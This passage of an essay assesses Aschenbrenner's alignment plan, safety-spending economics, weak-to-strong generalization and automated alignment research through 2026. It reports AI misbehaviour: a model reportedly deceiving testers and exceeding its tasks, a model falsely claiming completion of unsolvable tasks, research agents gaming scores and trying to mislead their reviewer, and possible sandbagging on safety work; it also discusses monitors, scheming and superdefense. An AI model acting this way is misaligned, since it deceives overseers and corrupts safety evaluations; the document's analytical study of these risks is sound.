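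which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 5% of GDP. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general: ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing them.

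Jones's figure of 5% of GDP is the value of removing the whole risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, it would justify 0.5% of GDP. His full model allows for uncertainty about how much the spending would reduce the risk, and in most of the cases he considers it still supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

That result doesn't translate into a share of company budgets. Jones's minimum, one per cent of US GDP, is roughly $300 billion. That is more than thirteen times what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure, which was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion a year at that rate. Jones asked what a country should pay to be safer, and much of the money might be better spent on things other than research at AI companies.

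Before he wrote about alignment, Aschenbrenner modelled a related question in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2020), in which society divides its scientists between raising consumption and building safety technology. As Gan summarises it, society moves scientists towards safety as it gets richer, provided that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. The best share for safety rises over time because a little more consumption matters much less to rich people than staying alive. In a later version, which Aschenbrenner wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, faster technological progress can reduce total risk if stagnation is also dangerous. That version treats technology as a single quantity, so it can't be used to work out how to divide a research budget.

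Gan's own model gives the opposite pattern. It covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At the start, a company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and the chance of catastrophe over the period is 75%. A regulator can then move compute to safety, as long as customers don't lose more than a set amount of service.

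| Compute for safety in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| About 15% throughout | 58% |
| About 26% early on, then 5% | 52% |

Spending early works better because what researchers learn early protects people through the later, more dangerous stages. But Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project example and assumed how quickly safety research produces results, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan also assumed that the danger ends after 18 months. When Gan let the danger continue, the chance of catastrophe under a constant share rose above 99%.

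The two models cover very different periods, so they don't really contradict each other, but neither recommends a constant share, let alone one third. Simplicity is the better argument for a fixed share, and Gan's results give it some support. When a regulator chose a constant share without knowing how productive safety research would be, the chance of catastrophe was less than 0.3 percentage points higher than when the regulator knew. But if the safety work also advanced capabilities, not knowing could raise the chance by 5.9 points at the main budget. The RLHF problem therefore affects how large the share should be as well as how to audit it.

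### Would companies spend enough without a rule?

Aschenbrenner thought self-interest should push companies to work on alignment. In his companion post on For Our Posterity, *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment*, he asked whether anyone would be allowed to deploy a system that experts thought had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He expected journalists, employees, boards and the national security establishment to intervene long before that. Even without a fear of extinction, a business could hardly use GPT-7 across the economy if nobody could stop it from breaking the law. A company that wanted to win the race, or to beat China, would therefore need an alignment method that worked clearly enough to win broad agreement. He thought even a 50% chance of facing this barrier would make alignment extremely valuable commercially.

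If Aschenbrenner was right, one reason companies would still invest too little is that they would receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can spend $1 billion to reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The spending protects an expected $1 billion of its shareholders' investment, so they break even. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit to the 340 million people in the United States alone is $3.4 trillion. The shareholders would also be protecting their own lives, but that adds very little to the company's benefit.

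Competition makes this worse. A company that publishes an alignment method helps its rivals, but if it keeps the method secret, it leaves them to release less safe systems. Aschenbrenner wondered in a footnote whether valuable alignment techniques would become trade secrets. A company that delays a release to work on alignment may also lose customers to one that doesn't. And if several companies make honest but imperfect estimates of the risk, the most optimistic will tend to release first, and it is the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

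Another weakness in the companion post's argument is that public pressure rewards a company for convincing people its system is safe, which isn't quite the same as making it safe. Aschenbrenner hoped for a solution that left no room for doubt, but his GPT-7 example shows how hard it would be for outsiders to check one.

Events in September 2026 gave his argument some support. OpenAI had expected to launch its GPT-6.1 Astra model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Then its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model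 had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

Poor alignment did stop a leading company from releasing a valuable product, much as Aschenbrenner had predicted. But the testers could see what was wrong. If the model had deceived them, it would have passed. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Losing a few weeks of sales gives a company good reason to fix the failures that tests reveal, but much less reason to fund years of research into failures that tests would miss. A company that holds back a release can also still use the model internally, where it might help to build the successor systems that worried Aschenbrenner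 most.

### Could safety research absorb the money?

A large safety budget is useful only if it can be spent well, and experienced alignment researchers are scarce. Raising the safety share in Olson's staff count to one third would take about 3,300 more people, over five times McAleese's 2025 count of technical safety researchers in the whole field. Applying the one-third share to research staff alone would take fewer people, but probably still more than the field could supply. New researchers also need supervision from senior ones, who would have less time for their own work. A company facing a deadline might find it easier to relabel existing staff as safety staff.

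This is a good argument against imposing a large staff quota quickly. It is less persuasive against a larger budget, because money can also buy compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members, and the company still refused its requests for chips. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet their quota by donating compute to outside safety organisations, which would help with a complaint would-be alignment researchers made in 2023. Money can also fund training programmes that produce more researchers, though not senior ones within a year or two.

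The benefit of extra compute is also limited. In Gan's model, half of what a company learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. This relationship is an assumption, but it fits Anthropic's remark that safety research usually needs less compute than training.

AI systems that do research let a company turn compute into labour, so a safety budget can now buy work that in 2023 would have required another researcher. IT之家 reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous on any task Anthropic measured. The estimate covers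 AI research in general, so the figure for alignment may be lower. Someone also still has to judge whether the work is any good, which is a problem too for Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal to devote much more compute to automated alignment research.

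## What did Aschenbrenner change in Situational Awareness, and how has his plan fared?

Soon after the 2023 essay, Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, and in December 2023 he and eleven others published its best-known paper. He also announced on his blog $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman AI, which was some help to readers who had looked for alignment funding in 2023 and found none. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays about the approach of superintelligence. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it read like the document that would persuade some general to act. An AI governance expert told the magazine that the series was a big achievement but that its ideas were not new.

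### A small model supervises a large one

In 2023 nobody could study how people would supervise a superhuman AI, because there wasn't one. For the Superalignment team's paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. (Collin Burns had also led the work on the truth-finding probe that Aschenbrenner admired.) The experiment had three steps:

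1. Train a small model on a task using correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. Train a second copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it can do.

The team then measured how much of the gap between the small model and the large one the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

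If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the result is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would score 0. The team hoped for a higher score because a large model has already learned a lot from its general training. A model that can write complicated code has probably learned, to some extent, to judge whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels may only need to show it which question to answer.

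With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and GPT-4 as the student, plain training recovered about half the gap on language tasks. The team recovered nearly 80% by adding a term that rewarded the student for confident answers, which lets it keep its own answer when a label looks wrong. On chess puzzles, the best method used a chain of intermediate models, each teaching a slightly larger one. No method worked on every task, and the results were worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. RLHF depends on this prediction, and the team concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

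The paper lists two ways in which the real problem may be harder. First, a superhuman model will know a lot about how people think, so it could easily learn to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. GPT-4 wasn't familiar with GPT-2's mistakes in this way. Second, GPT-4 had read a vast amount of human writing about tasks like the ones in the experiment, whereas nobody will have written down examples of superhuman work. The team also checked its methods against the correct answers many times while improving them, which nobody could do with a superhuman model. However, the team held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until the end.

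Later work has given the method only limited support. The research group EleutherAI tried several modifications, and only the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on how well the student can do, which come mainly from the supervisor's quality and the training objective. The supervisor has to be fairly accurate, and less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A student trained on its labels for too long also learns its errors. These limits are a problem because the method is intended for tasks that are too hard for the supervisor.

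### The plan

Aschenbrenner set out his new plan in the *IIIc. Superalignment* section of Situational Awareness. The first stage is to align "somewhat-superhuman" systems, the first ones able to automate AI research. He compared humans supervising these systems to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and humans supervising true superintelligence to a first-grader doing the same.

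He thought several methods could each cover part of that smaller gap. Judging work is easier than producing it, so experts can catch much of the misbehaviour in systems somewhat cleverer than they are. AI assistants can help them catch more, for example by pointing to one suspicious line in a million lines of code. But he doubted that an assistant would help much if the model invented quantum physics and its supervisor knew only Newtonian physics. For such cases he relied on generalization. A laboratory would train a model to be honest on questions that people can check and hope that it stayed honest on the rest, much as RLHF with English examples also improves a model's behaviour in French. Researchers would also look inside the models, read their written reasoning, and plant faults in them to see whether safety training removed those faults.

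His optimism about looking inside models was the least well supported. He was "increasingly bullish" about building an AI lie detector and cited the Burns probe as progress, but conceded in a footnote that a network might contain many features that look like truth, including what some particular human would think. Farquhar and colleagues had shown six months earlier that the probe picks up such features instead of truth, and later detectors have done badly against models trained to hide something.

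In the second stage, millions of copies of these somewhat-superhuman systems would work out how to align their successors. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to be willing to give this research a large fraction of their compute. He also wanted defences in case alignment failed, which he called "superdefense". Laboratories would keep the systems disconnected from the internet, remove dangerous biology and chemistry from their training, and have other AI systems monitor them, perhaps using as much compute as the work itself. He thought a true superintelligence could probably get past most of these defences, but they would leave more room for error.

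### What changed between 2023 and 2024

Aschenbrenner repeated his old complaint almost word for word: "Nobody's on the ball!" He now counted "maybe a few dozen serious researchers" working on the problem, about as many as he had found at the three leading laboratories in 2023. By his own count, the effort had barely grown. He still thought the problem was solvable.

In 2023 Aschenbrenner found it embarrassing that nobody had anything better than the laboratories' plan. In Situational Awareness he calls it the "default plan" and gives it a "pretty reasonable shot" of mostly working on the first somewhat-superhuman systems, though a footnote calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan" that might be the only one available. He now saw opportunities for easy progress throughout the field, and he thought alignment had turned out easier with deep learning than people once feared, because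 models often learn what their trainers meant. Part of his evidence was his own team's paper, which he admitted might bias him.

By 2024, Aschenbrenner's main fear was the intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress once AI systems do AI research. In 2023 he had raised it as one objection among several. He still thought it might take less than a year, so alignment methods could stop working within months, and the first serious failure might already be a catastrophe. He expected the final systems to reflect a decade's worth of technical change and probably no longer reason in English.

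Aschenbrenner's optimism depends on progress staying gradual enough for people to find and fix mistakes, but he expects that condition to fail when it matters most. The chapter never resolves this tension. Forecasters still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In November 2026, Ege Erdil put the chance of one before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

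He had also lost some faith that outside pressure would keep companies careful, and wrote that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. He no longer considered misaligned superintelligence the greatest danger of AI, and worried more about new weapons, destructive wars and authoritarian states that might use superintelligence to rule indefinitely. This helps explain why he argued against a pause, which would do little about a rival government that kept developing AI.

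### Should development stop instead?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed with much of *Situational Awareness*, including that superintelligence was more likely 5 or 15 years away than 50 and that its developers weren't serious about the risks. But he thought Aschenbrenner was wrong that it could be aligned in time. He argued that the plan needed several scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that has moved slowly, and then a large government bureaucracy to apply them almost without error. He compared this to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. A ban would require much less, he argued, because governments ban things all the time. He wanted the United States to lead an international alliance against smarter-than-human AI. If some governments weren't yet convinced, the alliance could begin by confining advanced development to a few monitored computing centres. A year later, Bensinger,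 tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Problem* that human extinction was the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

Aschenbrenner had already argued that a treaty would be unstable, because a country that broke it might gain a decisive and permanent lead. How much weight this argument deserves depends on the risk of catastrophe. At his 2023 estimate of 5%, losing the race to a hostile power may well look worse than racing, but at 90%, almost any delay is worth trying, even one that probably won't last.

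The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the best reply on tractability in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He used to ask how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence by themselves, but came to think they need only build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. That can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith expects it to be much easier. If he is right, the slow progress of a few hundred human researchers is a poor guide to how fast the work could go.

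Time still matters even if Carlsmith's reply is right, and he too wants AI development to slow down. His reply fails if nobody can tell good automated research from bad.

### Can AI systems do the research?

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. The easiest work to judge is the kind where success is measured by a number. Ordinary science is harder, but people can check it with experiments and proofs. Conceptual work is hardest, because people can only think about whether it is right, and philosophers and futurists have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Much alignment research is ordinary science, so Carlsmith expects AI to do that part first and then help test ways of judging the conceptual part. But capabilities research has far more work of the easiest kind, so AI may speed it up sooner.

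Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that automated research could lead a laboratory to believe a dangerous model was safe even if no AI system attempted sabotage. Someone eventually has to combine all the evidence into one estimate of whether the next model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. No experiment can settle this directly, since the laboratory can't release the model somewhere dangerous to see what it does.

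Combining the results of several papers can also lead to a badly wrong conclusion, even if each paper is sound on its own terms. Suppose the chance that the next model is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, in which case the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming is 33%.

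Human researchers make this mistake as well, but Bowkis and colleagues think it will be worse with AI. Copies of one model share their blind spots, and training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as giving a secret test of scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Errors are already common on hard tasks. When given coding problems that had no solution, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed 29% of the time to have finished. People can catch that easily now, but they may miss similar errors in a safety assessment thousands of pages long.

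The paper proposes two remedies, better generalization and better scalable oversight. Both were among Aschenbrenner's methods for the first stage, so automated research can't make the plan work if that stage fails.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, flattery of the user and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing their findings. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, training it for about half an hour per attempt. A separate program scored the results on several public tests and rejected methods that clearly made the model less capable.

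For all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved results on a test they had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

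This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The fixes were also partial. In the runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the agents at best closed between a quarter and a third of the gap to a perfect score on flattery. All ten winning methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, and the capability check could miss drops of about ten percentage points. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by re-running the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, though in eight cases they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals.

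In another experiment, closer to Aschenbrenner's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise that same audit score, and Opus 4.8 was only two points ahead of it on the capability index the study used (158 to 156).

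So AI can already do useful alignment research when a good test exists. Chen and colleagues chose problems that had such tests, which puts their study at the easy end of Carlsmith's range. It doesn't address the judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues, which is whether passing all the tests means that the next model is safe. The strongest models also aren't all equally helpful. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #194*, in November, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A model that underperforms may be worse at safety work, in which case alignment will lag behind capabilities, or it may be holding back on purpose, in which case nobody should hand the research over to it.

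### How two of his bets have turned out

Aschenbrenner expected good behaviour to carry over from the situations a model is trained on to those people can't supervise. There is evidence for this. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misconduct in a set of fictional dilemmas almost disappeared. Training a model directly on cases resembling that test improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits. In December, however, Jack Lindsey wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations.

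These findings are compatible, since some training generalizes well and much of it doesn't. Aschenbrenner was right that fairly simple methods could push generalization in a good direction. But the science he hoped for, which would predict when those methods work, doesn't exist yet. Without it, a laboratory can only learn how a model will behave in a new situation by testing it there, which doesn't help when people can't judge the results.

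Aschenbrenner's other bet was on readable reasoning. He thought the first AGIs would probably think in written English, and that simple measures could keep this writing legible and honest for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the newest models can already do more of their hard thinking without writing it down. He had predicted that readable reasoning would eventually end, but his plan depends on it lasting until AI systems have taken over much of the alignment research.

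### Views at the end of 2026

Experts who know the plan well are not confident in it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) wrote that most current models were pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about later ones. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, said in a June 2026 interview that the companies' plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would keep working once AI surpassed human level, according to Tom Reed's summary for 80,000 Hours.

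Paul Christiano, whose theoretical work Aschenbrenner had doubted in 2023, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" and wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Two months later he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find the answer during the intelligence explosion.

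That is nearly Aschenbrenner's second stage, but the two men disagree about whether to go ahead with it now. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models from theft and are better prepared on alignment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies continue as fast as they can.

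Aschenbrenner's recent remarks are mostly about timing. He now runs an investment fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial stake in his forecasts. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, but he still expects next year to be the last in which modern life "still feels a little normal", according to ponder's *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I*. In November he told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The front page of his blog lists nothing on alignment after *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that laboratories were not on track to have the defences or the decision-making that his plan requires. If his new date is right, they have about two years at most to put both in place.
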